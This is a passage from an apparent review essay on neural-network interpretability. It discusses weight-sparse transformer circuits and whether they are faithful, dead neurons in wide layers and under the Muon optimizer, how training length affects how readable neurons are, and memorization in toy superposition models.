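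Ferrao and colleagues concluded that their models became more interpretable while becoming less sparse, which would be evidence against the idea that sparsity makes neurons readable. But they measured sparsity with the L1 norm, taking a higher value to mean less sparsity, and the L1 norm adds up the sizes of numbers without counting how many are zero. The activations (1, 0, 0, 0) have an L1 norm of 1, while (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) have a lower norm of 0.8 even though four times as many neurons are active. The higher L1 norm they found could simply mean that the numbers got larger. The paper is also inconsistent about whether it measured activations or weights.

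A better reason to question the simple explanation is that nothing limits activity in these models after training, yet their neurons were still somewhat easier to explain. Training with few active units may lead neurons to specialize even if many of them are active later. However, the difference of 0.05 is small and comes from one self-ablating model.

### Removing connections

A neuron that is rarely active can still have thousands of connections, which makes it hard to trace what affects it and what it affects. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training transformers on Python code and, after each training step, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense models and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

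To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. When a sparse and a dense model had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections.

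The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the whole circuit consists of nine of them.

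Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. One model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. A longer list should weaken that average and lead to errors, and the full model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

When Gao and colleagues widened the model by increasing the length of its vector, without adding layers, they got a better trade-off between loss and circuit size. When they also kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, the wider models both predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Doubling the number of neurons without adding non-zero weights halves the average number of connections per neuron and allows more ways to arrange those connections during training. Kong and colleagues saw a similar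 benefit when they split neurons in much smaller networks.

This result is more encouraging for larger models than most comparisons between dense models. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the width multiplier, because the vector grew too. It also measures circuit size instead of how readable the neurons are. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their circuits were often still spread over several neurons that also did other things, especially in harder tasks, though less than in dense models. They suggest that much wider layers, with millions of neurons instead of thousands, might fix this.

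Gao and colleagues also limited activations, but only to one in four. A mild limit helped, while a very strict one made the trade-off worse. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from Korznikov and colleagues' TopK model, which keeps fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Their limit applied only to MLP neurons, while Gao and colleagues applied theirs throughout the network, including to attention and to what each layer reads from the residual stream. The two groups also measured different things.

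### The cost of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up those blocks without saving much work. Training also takes more compute because the method has to evaluate every possible weight at each step to select which ones to keep. The essay *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this a "terrible cost" of a very direct way to guarantee that neurons have few interactions.

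Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones. They have instead started using sparse models to study existing dense ones. For each dense model, they train a sparse model and "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on line endings, worked less well.

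### Whether the small circuits are accurate

A small circuit can reproduce a model's answer without showing how the model reached it. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

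Drori then tested whether the search could find a circuit for a task the model had never learned. The original task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the altered task, the correct continuations were "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95 percent of the time, though it used about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real task. By choosing which units to remove, the search can apparently build a new mechanism out of parts that do something else in the full model.

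Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. A circuit can do well on these by predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero.

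These results cast doubt on the search method, but they don't show that sparse training fails to make models more interpretable. Drori also set the removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues held them at their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that using averages might have been more accurate. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit from the full model, and performance on the task collapsed.

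The circuits in the TopK model should be interpreted with similar caution, because Korznikov and colleagues also set everything outside the circuit to zero. They searched for circuits for 16 story prompts. For 15 of these, 50 or fewer neurons could preserve 95 percent of the probability that the full model gave to its answer, and the median was 12. But the full model did not always need these small circuits. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to preserve 96 percent of the probability of "mirror". The full model still kept 90 percent of that probability when those three were removed, so it must have had other ways to reach the same answer.

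### Interpreting one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task by asking when each weight matters across ordinary text. They tested weights from MLP layers as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write short Python functions that try to identify those places, such as one that returns true when the current word is "import" or "from".
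3. Restore the weight only where a function returns true, and measure how much of the lost performance returns (the recovery).
4. Restore it only where the function returns false, and measure the same thing (the inverse).

The score for each function is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

If restoring the weight at the predicted places recovers 90 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 20 percent, the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and returns true for at most half the text. The strictest version of the test also requires the score to hold up on ten new samples of text.

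| Model | Training text | Weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | Short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | Short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | Varied text | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The two models from Drori are the fairest to compare because they have the same architecture and training text. Between them, sparsity raised the share of interpretable weights about sixfold, but more than 90 percent of the sparse model's non-zero weights still did not count as interpretable.

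Part of the difference may be due to measurement noise. Removing one weight from a dense model usually has a tiny effect, so a weight could fail the test because its effect is too small to measure reliably. In Pythia-70m, which is dense, only about half of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between weights, compared with 85 to 90 percent in the sparse models. The test also misses weights whose role depends on meaning or on distant text, because the functions look only at nearby tokens.

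For one neuron in the sparse code model, the method gave a more detailed account than a neuron-level explanation would. The neuron responds mostly to numbers, so "detects digits" is a fair summary of its activations. But of its nine non-zero input weights, some matter for single-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. A dense neuron in a model with a vector of 2,048 numbers would have 2,048 input weights to examine.

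## Dead neurons in wide layers

The argument for width assumes that the extra neurons can represent features. In very wide layers, some of those neurons are dead, meaning they never activate. This is why Korznikov and colleagues did not choose their widest sparse model. In some ordinary language models, most of the neurons in a layer are dead.

### How a neuron dies

A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever the sum w · x + b is zero or negative. Training changes the neuron's weights in proportion to the gradient, which measures how the loss L responds to small changes in them:

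∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) x if w · x + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

If the sum is negative for every input in the training data, the gradient is always zero and the incoming weights stop learning. The outgoing weights stop too, because their gradient is proportional to the neuron's output, which is also zero.

*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (Rister and Rubin, 2020) describes neuron death geometrically. A neuron outputs zero for every input on one side of a plane, and it is dead if all its data lie on that side. A dead neuron can't move its plane, but changes in earlier layers can move data across it. For example, a neuron with weights (1, −1) and no bias is inactive on the inputs (0.2, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.5), which give sums of −0.7 and −0.4. If the earlier layers change so that the first number in each input rises by 0.8, the sums become 0.1 and 0.4, and the neuron is active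 again.

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) observed this in a six-layer transformer with 32,768 neurons per layer. In the last layer, 12.2 percent of neurons were inactive on the first batch of training data but active by the end of training, compared with 0.05 percent in the first layer, which has little before it that can change.

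Dying is easier than reviving. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, explain this by the noise in training, which comes from estimating each gradient on a few examples. Noise moves the weights of live neurons at random, but it stops as soon as a neuron dies. In their simplest model, a weight starts at w₀, wanders at random and stops for good if it reaches zero. With learning rate η, the probability that it is still moving after t steps is

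erf(w₀ / √(2ηt))

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. If w₀ is 1 and η is 0.01, this is 68 percent after 100 steps and 38 percent after 400. The model predicts that every neuron eventually dies. In real networks deaths level off, because gradients shrink as the network fits its data.

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested how noise affects neuron death in small networks that classified handwritten digits. Adding random noise to the weights of only the live neurons killed many more neurons than adding it to the weights of all neurons, since noise can also revive dead ones. In ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, over 99 percent of the neurons that died under the common optimizer Adam never revived. With an older optimizer, about 75 percent of the neurons that died were still dead at the end.

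A neuron in a TopK layer can also die because its sum is never among the K largest, even if that sum is positive on every input. The layer then always sets the neuron's output to zero, so the neuron gets no gradient.

### How the definition changes the count

The number of neurons that look dead depends partly on how much text is tested. Wild and Anderson counted active neurons in single sequences of 512 tokens and in batches of 16 sequences. The table shows the percentage of neurons that were never active in each case.

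| Layer | Inactive for 512 tokens | Inactive for 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 27.0% |
| 5 | 49.3% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 4.4% |

The larger sample barely changes the number of apparently dead neurons in the first layer, but reduces it by nine-tenths in the last. Even 8,192 tokens are too few to identify neurons that rarely activate. A neuron with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of activating on each token has a 92 percent chance of staying inactive for all 8,192, but would activate about 200 times in 20 million tokens.

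*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts dead units over windows of 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens. It also reports a recovery rate, the share of units dead in one window that are active in the next.

A neuron can be dead under a frequency threshold but alive under a rule that a dead neuron must never activate. Korznikov and colleagues set their threshold at one activation per million tokens, so they would count a neuron that activates on one token in two million as dead. On 20 million tokens, that neuron would activate about ten times, so it would be alive under the stricter rule.

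Smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU rarely output exactly zero, so in models that use them, Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted a neuron as dead if its activation always stayed within 0.1 of zero. In the first layer, 21.5 percent of neurons were dead in Phi-2, which uses GELU, and 23.4 percent in OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU. At most 0.05 percent were dead in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen models, which use SiLU.

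Part of this difference may come from how "dead" is defined. SiLU turns a sum of −1 into −0.27, so a neuron whose sum is always −1 counts as alive in Llama-2 but would be dead with a ReLU. Counting it as alive is partly reasonable, since it still receives a gradient and can recover.

### More neurons than patterns

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) made the best-known count of dead neurons in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They ran Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, code and legal documents, and counted the neurons that never activated. Larger models had more dead neurons, and in some layers of the largest model, over 70 percent were dead. Almost all the dead neurons were in the first half of each model. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the live neurons also activated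 least often.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have few patterns to represent relative to their number of neurons. These layers mostly deal with words and short phrases, which are limited in number, so a model can give some of them dedicated neurons. Later layers represent finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons.

The live neurons offer some support for this. Voita and colleagues searched for token detectors, defined as neurons that respond to at most five tokens, activate at least 95 percent of the time when one of these appears, and activate on little else. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. Most detected variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. No layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers mostly covered different tokens, more than 10,000 in total.

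Voita and colleagues could also describe how these neurons affect the output. One detector for "school" promotes possible next words such as "district" and suppresses "school" itself. More than 80 percent of the token detectors suppress the tokens they detect, which apparently helps the model replace its representation of the current word with a prediction of the next one.

The width argument predicts this kind of specialization when neurons are plentiful. But strict token detectors make up only about 0.2 percent of the largest model's roughly 2.4 million neurons. The models also differ in depth and vector length, so the trend can't be attributed to width alone.

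The 350-million-parameter OPT model doesn't fit the explanation. It had no dead neurons, and its neurons didn't specialize in a few tokens as those of the other models did. It applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP layer, while the others apply it before. The number of English words and phrases is the same for all of them, so a small design choice can apparently determine whether neurons die.

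### Testing whether dead neurons are spare

If dead neurons are unnecessary, a model should do equally well without them. Wild and Anderson tested this by training their six-layer model, counting the neurons active in a batch at the end of training, and training a new model with only that many neurons in each layer.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in first layer | 32,768 | 7,455 |
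| Neurons used | 7,455 | 1,364 |
| Share used | 22.7% | 18.2% |

The second model left about the same share of its first layer unused as the first model did, and it performed substantially worse. Having too many neurons for the available patterns therefore doesn't explain why most of the layer was inactive.

In another test, after 50,000 of the million training steps, Wild and Anderson permanently switched off every neuron that was inactive in the current batch. This removed about 30 percent of the model's neurons without measurably affecting accuracy. When they switched off the same share at random, performance collapsed.

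So these neurons could be removed once they had died, but starting with fewer neurons did harm. This may be because each neuron starts with different random weights and only some starting points are useful. Wild and Anderson similarly suggest that a layer can use a roughly fixed fraction of its initial neurons. A wider layer would then have more useful neurons and more dead ones.

The timing of the deaths also suggests that they are not simply accidents, as in the usual account, where an unlucky batch causes a large update that pushes a neuron permanently below zero. Few neurons died in the first 8,000 steps of Wild and Anderson's main run, when the learning rate was highest. Deaths then rose steeply, and the number of active neurons had mostly settled by 70,000 steps.

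Large updates may still play a role. In their comparison of learning rates, the first layer used 37 percent of its neurons when the peak rate was 0.001, 13 percent when it was 0.003, and 20 percent when it was 0.005, so the share didn't fall steadily as the rate rose. Comparing dead neurons across widths could therefore mislead if the learning rate also differs.

Another experiment supports the idea that dead neurons are spare. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with a mild L1 penalty on activations. More than 30 percent of neurons became permanently inactive, starting very early in training, yet average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2 percent, compared with 46.4 percent without the penalty.

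Cetin and colleagues then revived almost all the dead neurons by mixing a little random noise into their weights after every training step. The extra live neurons made almost no difference to performance. Accuracy was 46.6 percent, and the loss was 2.298 instead of 2.297. Each token still activated about 29 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer.

### Dead neurons and the Muon optimizer

Some neurons die because the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, updates them unevenly. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) traced this problem in Muon, an optimizer that several developers of large language models have adopted. A layer's incoming weights form a matrix with one row per neuron. Muon rescales each update to this matrix so that it is equally strong in every direction of the input space, but some neurons can still get a smaller share of the update than others.

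Suppose a layer has m neurons and its input vector has n numbers, with m larger than n. The squared length of a neuron's row in the rescaled update is called its leverage. The leverages add up to n, so their average is n/m. With four neurons and two inputs, both of these updates satisfy Muon's rule:

| Neuron | Unequal update | Equal update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0) |
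| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0.71) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0.71) |

In the unequal update, neurons 3 and 4 don't change. A neuron with weak gradients tends to get small updates, so it may never become useful enough to receive stronger gradients. Neurons can't die this way if the layer has as many neurons as inputs, because every row of the update must then have length 1. This kind of neuron death requires a width multiplier above 1, which most transformers have.

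Dewulf and colleagues looked for dead neurons in two published models trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if its leverage was below 1 percent of the average and its typical activation was below 5 percent of the layer's median. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28 percent of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead. Its later layers are mixtures of experts, each with fewer neurons than inputs, and did not have this problem. In Rnj-1, 5,633 of 524,288 neurons (1.1 percent) were dead, mostly in the first ten layers.

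Nearly all of these neurons were dead on all four datasets tested, which included web text, code and mathematics, so they probably don't specialize in one of these kinds of text. We can't tell from the published models whether Muon was responsible, because there are no matching versions trained with another optimizer. Muon can't have caused the dead neurons in OPT, because OPT is older than Muon.

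The better evidence comes from models that Dewulf and colleagues trained themselves. In a 340-million-parameter transformer, giving every neuron an update of equal size prevented neuron death and reduced the loss from 2.591 to 2.561. Their optimizer, Aurora, alternates between equalizing the sizes of the neurons' updates and applying Muon's rescaling. It raised the average benchmark score of a 1.1-billion-parameter model from 56.0 to 57.2. In the smaller model, Aurora's advantage over Muon grew with the width multiplier.

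One would expect this if Muon wastes more neurons in wider layers. But equal updates also change how the live neurons learn, so having fewer dead neurons may explain only part of the improvement.

### How many live neurons widening adds

In several experiments, wider layers had a larger share of dead neurons. Wild and Anderson compared layers of 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 neurons and found that the wider ones used a smaller share of their neurons, both on each token and over a whole batch. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that the dead share rose when they widened ResNet-18. They state the opposite in one sentence of their paper, but their figure and explanation both have the dead share rising with width. The number of live neurons still increased.

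Wider layers reduce the risk that a whole network is dead before training begins. Rister and Rubin proved that a ReLU network with k layers of n neurons starts alive with a probability of at least (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ. For 20 layers, this lower bound is about 28 percent with four neurons per layer and 99.97 percent with 16. But a network counts as alive if its last layer has at least one live neuron, so this result doesn't imply that a wider layer has a smaller share of dead neurons.

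The TopK models of Korznikov and colleagues allow a more exact count because they differ only in width and the number of active neurons. The counts in the table come from applying the reported dead rates to the number of neurons in a layer.

| Width multiplier | Active per token | Neurons | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 8,192 | 3.5% | 7,905 |
| 64 | 8 | 16,384 | 22.9% | 12,632 |
| 64 | 16 | 16,384 | 15.7% | 13,812 |

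With eight neurons active per token, doubling the width adds 8,192 neurons but increases the number of live ones by only about 4,700, or 60 percent. Allowing 16 active neurons keeps about 1,200 more alive. This fits how neurons die in a TopK layer, since widening the layer makes more neurons compete for the same number of active slots.

Dead neurons also weaken the effect of width on specialization. Among live neurons, the average activation frequency falls from about one token in 990 to one in 1,580, instead of halving.

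Korznikov and colleagues regularly reset neurons that had almost stopped activating, which probably lowered the dead rates. Some of the live neurons may also have been reset so recently that they had little time to learn.

### Consequences for readability

What matters for the width argument is whether a dead neuron could have taken over a feature from a mixed one.

If the dead neurons are surplus, a shortage of neurons can't explain the mixing that remains in the layer. Cetin and colleagues' models seem closest to this case, because reviving their dead neurons barely changed performance. If the neurons died because of a fault in training, some live neurons may be mixed only because the dead ones were unavailable, and a better optimizer could make the layer more readable. Dewulf and colleagues' results make this plausible for Muon, but they measured performance, not readability. Wild and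 Anderson's model fits neither case well, since its dead neurons were useless late in training but starting without them hurt performance.

Dead neurons can also distort comparisons between the share of readable neurons in a narrow layer and in a wide one, as in the earlier example. If the same fraction of live neurons is readable in both TopK layers with eight active neurons, counting dead neurons as unreadable makes the readable share about a fifth lower in the wider layer than in the narrower one.

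Ignoring dead neurons is safe only if they stay inactive on new text. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of the neurons they counted as dead may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. A neuron that activates on one token in 100 million has an 82 percent chance of staying inactive for 20 million tokens. Anyone concerned about rare behaviour could permanently switch off the neurons that appear dead, as Wild and Anderson did without measurably reducing accuracy, but that might also remove a rarely used ability that the model needs.

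## Training length and overparameterization

Researchers scored most of the networks described so far only once, at the end of training. But neurons change throughout training, so a comparison of widths could depend on when training stopped. It could also depend on how much data the networks had.

Width is easy to confuse with the number of parameters per training example, which is high in an overparameterized network, and with the number of passes over the data, or epochs. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, or about 20 for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Training it for 100 epochs instead of one changes neither that ratio nor the width. Training it on a tenth of the images raises the ratio to about 200 without changing the width.

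Widening a network usually also increases the number of parameters per training example. Korznikov and colleagues trained all their models on the same stories, so their widest dense model had 64 times as many MLP weights per token of text as their narrowest. Kong and colleagues came closer to changing width alone, because they split neurons without adding non-zero weights.

### An early peak in a ResNet-50

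Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and calculated its average Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) after each one. The average jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined over the rest of training as accuracy rose. After one epoch, the network scored higher than any of their 835 finished models, the best of which averaged 0.91.

The jump came mostly from the later layers, and the early layers did not improve in the first epoch. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a new network improves fastest by learning simple detectors that people easily understand, such as one for blue, since blue in an image makes a fish more likely. They suggest that more complex detectors, which are harder to understand, replace these later in training. The images that activated some of the units with the largest drops in interpretability fit this account, but a few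 units are not enough to show that replacement explains the whole decline.

Other explanations are possible. Units could be taking on additional meanings, or more units' scores could be falling to near chance. The image-similarity function behind the MIS may also handle colours better than objects that appear in many poses.

One could test the hypothesis by labelling what each unit detects at every checkpoint and separately measuring how many meanings it has. If Zimmermann and colleagues are right, scores should fall mainly in units that switch from colours or shapes to objects, and stay the same in units that keep their concept. If mixing is responsible, the number of meanings per unit should rise, even in units whose main concept stays the same. Human ratings would show whether the similarity function is causing the fall in scores.

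Bau and colleagues had already done part of this in 2017, when they labelled the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer during training on 2.4 million photographs of scenes. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images, slightly more than one pass over the data. The channels did not go through a stage of detecting textures or materials first. Zhou and colleagues extended the run to 3 million steps, about 320 passes, and reached the same conclusion. Individual channels did change. Two detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes, but that is a change from one kind of object to another.

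This counts against a general shift from simple to complex detectors, at least in that layer of AlexNet. It doesn't rule out such a shift in ResNet-50, whose score covered nearly all layers and peaked after only one pass.

Zhou and colleagues also took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes. Of its 256 channels, 139 still detected the same concept afterward. Most of the other 117 switched to a concept that looked similar in shape, texture or colour, for example from white dogs to waterfalls. A label that fits a neuron at one checkpoint may therefore be wrong at a later one.

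*GAN Dissection* (2018) studied a network that generates pictures of bedrooms. As training went on, more units matched objects, they matched more types of object, and their average IoU rose. However, this generator starts training with low-resolution pictures, which may contain few recognizable objects to match.

### Longer training on a small dataset

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports longer runs on a small subset of ImageNet with 26 categories. With so few images, a ResNet-50 has several hundred parameters per image instead of about 20. The study used three measures, all based on the 50 test images that activate each neuron most:

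- Clarity is how similar the images are to each other.
- Polysemanticity is how different they are when split into two groups.
- Redundancy is how closely a neuron's images resemble those of the most similar other neuron.

The table compares scores (in percent) after about 40 epochs with scores at the end of the reported run, which was epoch 200 for ResNet-50 and epoch 400 for the others.

| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
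|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.7 to 43.3 | 91.5 to 92.2 | 85.3 to 82.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.2 to 46.6 | 88.6 to 85.9 | 91.6 to 88.4 |
| VGG-13 | 42.2 to 42.7 | 83.1 to 82.9 | 82.8 to 81.3 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | 36.4 to 33.8 | 84.1 to 85.0 | 82.0 to 76.7 |

Clarity fell in three of the four networks, but polysemanticity showed no consistent trend. This mildly supports the idea that neurons become more complex rather than more mixed. However, the changes are small, and ResNet-50's clarity moved by several points between consecutive checkpoints.

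The learning rate usually falls during training, and it affected how many neurons were monosemantic in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks. It probably mattered little at the end of these runs, because clarity changed by less than a point when the learning rate dropped tenfold after epoch 300 and again after epoch 370.

On the full ImageNet dataset, however, the same study found that a more extensively trained ResNet-50 had clearer neurons than the standard version. The standard network used one mop-like feature to recognize both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a coat like a mop, while the better-trained network had a separate feature for the dog. The study suggests that longer training reduced clarity on the small dataset because the networks overfitted, learning details of the training images that don't help with new ones.

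Overfitting could plausibly explain the result on the small dataset, but it probably doesn't explain the decline that Zimmermann and colleagues saw, since their network trained on all of ImageNet and its accuracy kept rising. The two ResNet-50s may also differ in more than training length, and clarity in the last hidden layer is a different measure from the average MIS of a whole network.

Another experiment in the study kept the networks, images and number of epochs the same but made the task easier, telling animals from objects instead of distinguishing 26 categories. Redundancy rose and clarity fell in all four networks, with clarity dropping from 44.3 to 29.8 percent in ResNet-50. Networks with more neurons than they need may therefore develop near-copies instead of a wider range of clear detectors. The drop in clarity doesn't necessarily mean that neurons mix more concepts, since a neuron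 that responds to every kind of animal still has a single meaning even though the images vary.

### Language models during training

Bills and colleagues tested how training time affects the scores of GPT-4's explanations. More recent work follows particular neurons or features through training.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models that keep only the largest entries of their hidden vectors, so that each entry can act as a neuron. During training, one entry gradually came to respond selectively to the word "work" in nearly all layers. But the researchers picked this neuron because it had specialized, so it doesn't show what happens to a typical one. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) cites the opposite observation, that monosemantic neurons tended to become polysemantic during training, perhaps because polysemantic neurons represent information more efficiently.

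Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, followed neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, over two trillion tokens of training. The method measures how strongly each neuron responds to a Python concept, relative to how much the neuron's activation varies on ordinary text. It also estimates measurement noise, so it can distinguish real changes between checkpoints from chance ones. It shows which neurons respond to a concept at each stage, but not how easy the average neuron is to interpret.

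Much of the change in sparse autoencoder features seems to happen early. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) matched features across seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and found that most events in their histories fell in the first 7 percent of training.

However, such histories can depend on the method. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted a single set of features to many checkpoints of the weights that Pythia-1B uses to turn its final vector into predictions. About 24 percent of the features peaked early and then decayed. When the fit to the same model left out checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02 percent did. Scoring neurons directly avoids this problem, because a neuron keeps its place in the network from one checkpoint to the next.

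Most neuron deaths in Wild and Anderson's transformer happened after the first 8,000 steps, so they can still change which neurons an average includes.

### Storing examples instead of features

A network trained on too little data may not learn any general features. Henighan, Carter and colleagues studied this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) using the toy model of superposition, which compresses features into a shorter list of numbers, h, and is trained to reconstruct them from h.

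Henighan and colleagues used 10,000 features, each present in one example out of 1,000, so an example had about ten. They scaled every example to length 1. In the main experiment, h had only two numbers. They varied the number of training examples, T, but kept the model's size the same and always made 50,000 passes over the data.

When the model was trained on few examples, the directions of individual features looked disordered, but the values of h for the training examples were evenly spaced around a circle. The model was storing whole examples in superposition.

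This can work perfectly on the training data. Suppose ten examples have no features in common and lie on a circle of radius r, 36 degrees apart. When the model receives one of them, the signal for that example's features is proportional to r², and the signal for its neighbours' features is proportional to r² cos 36°, or 0.81r². Biases that subtract 0.81r² remove the neighbours and leave 0.19r² for the correct example. If r² is about 5.2, this equals 1 and the output is exactly right. In general, the model needs

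r² = 1 / (1 − cos(360°/T))

For 100 examples, r² is about 507. With unlimited numerical precision, two dimensions could therefore store any number of such examples.

The model would still do badly on new examples. In a training set of 100 examples, fewer than 10 percent of the features appear even once.

With many examples, the model instead represented five features as directions that formed a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. The loss on new examples peaked between these two regimes, so more data made the model worse before making it better, a pattern known as double descent. Two outside researchers replicated the main findings, although in one replication general features appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000.

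Henighan and colleagues could not at first explain what the model did between the memorizing and generalizing regimes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) attributes some of this behaviour to training that had failed to find the best solution. Memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, though above 1,000 the model had to memorize clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. The models that learned general features from 10,000 examples had therefore not reached the lowest possible training loss, so minimizing training loss could favour memorization.

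### What determines when general features appear

In a comment published with the paper by Henighan and colleagues, Adam Jermyn tested two explanations for when the switch to general features happens. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, so a stronger penalty on large weights might bring the switch forward, but it made no difference. The frequency of the features did. If each feature appears in a fraction p of examples, the switch came when

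T × p ≈ 10

so each feature had to appear about ten times. With p = 0.001, this takes about 10,000 examples. With p = 0.0001, it takes about 100,000.

The model has 20,000 weights and 10,000 biases in both cases, so the switch comes at about three parameters per example in the first case and 0.3 in the second. This means we can't predict whether a network will memorize from the number of parameters per example alone. The rule also fitted less well when h had more than two numbers.

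If real networks behave similarly, one network could learn general features for common things and memorize examples of rare ones. Jermyn found this mixture when he repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network memorized the repeated example in place of one of its five general features.

### Wide networks with too little data

Henighan and colleagues also varied the length of h together with the number of examples. For some amounts of data, a larger model had a higher loss on new examples than a smaller one. This result doesn't show how model size affects the readability of neurons, because the entries of h aren't neurons.

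Memorization may be a problem for the width argument. A network that memorizes stores training examples, which can far outnumber its neurons. If a layer of 16,000 neurons memorized a million images, the images would have to share neurons, even if the task involved only a few thousand useful features. Memorized examples are also well suited to sharing neurons, since only one is present at a time and they can't interfere with each other.

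A network could in principle give a memorized example its own neuron, and that neuron might look monosemantic. If it responded only to one training photograph and a few near-duplicates, for example, it would get a high score on the training images but reveal nothing about how the network handles new ones. Zimmermann and colleagues took the images for the MIS from ImageNet's training set, so their score can't distinguish such a neuron from a general detector. Scoring neurons on images left out of training would help.

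More passes over the same data can sometimes reduce memorization. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only after much more training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this in networks that learned modular addition (addition on a clock face). A general solution based on trigonometric identities formed gradually while the network still relied on memorized answers. Performance on new problems jumped once the general solution took over and the memorizing parts disappeared. Stopping training early would have left a network that was much harder to understand.

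*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) proposed that grokking and double descent have the same underlying learning dynamics. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explained both as a competition between memorizing and general circuits, and extended this account to different model sizes and amounts of data. But grokking experiments use small datasets and many passes over them, and nobody has shown that their quantitative results carry over to the training of large language models. In very wide networks, lazy training might also leave neurons almost unchanged however long training lasts.

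Korznikov and colleagues released a checkpoint for every tenth of training, so other researchers could directly test how width and training length interact by scoring dense models of seven widths at ten stages. This would show whether the wide models' advantage appears early or late. Scoring 400 neurons per checkpoint instead of 100 would halve the sampling uncertainty. To test the effect of too little data, researchers would have to train new narrow and wide models on smaller and smaller samples of the stories, then score their neurons on stories left out of training.

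## Whether readable neurons make a large network understandable

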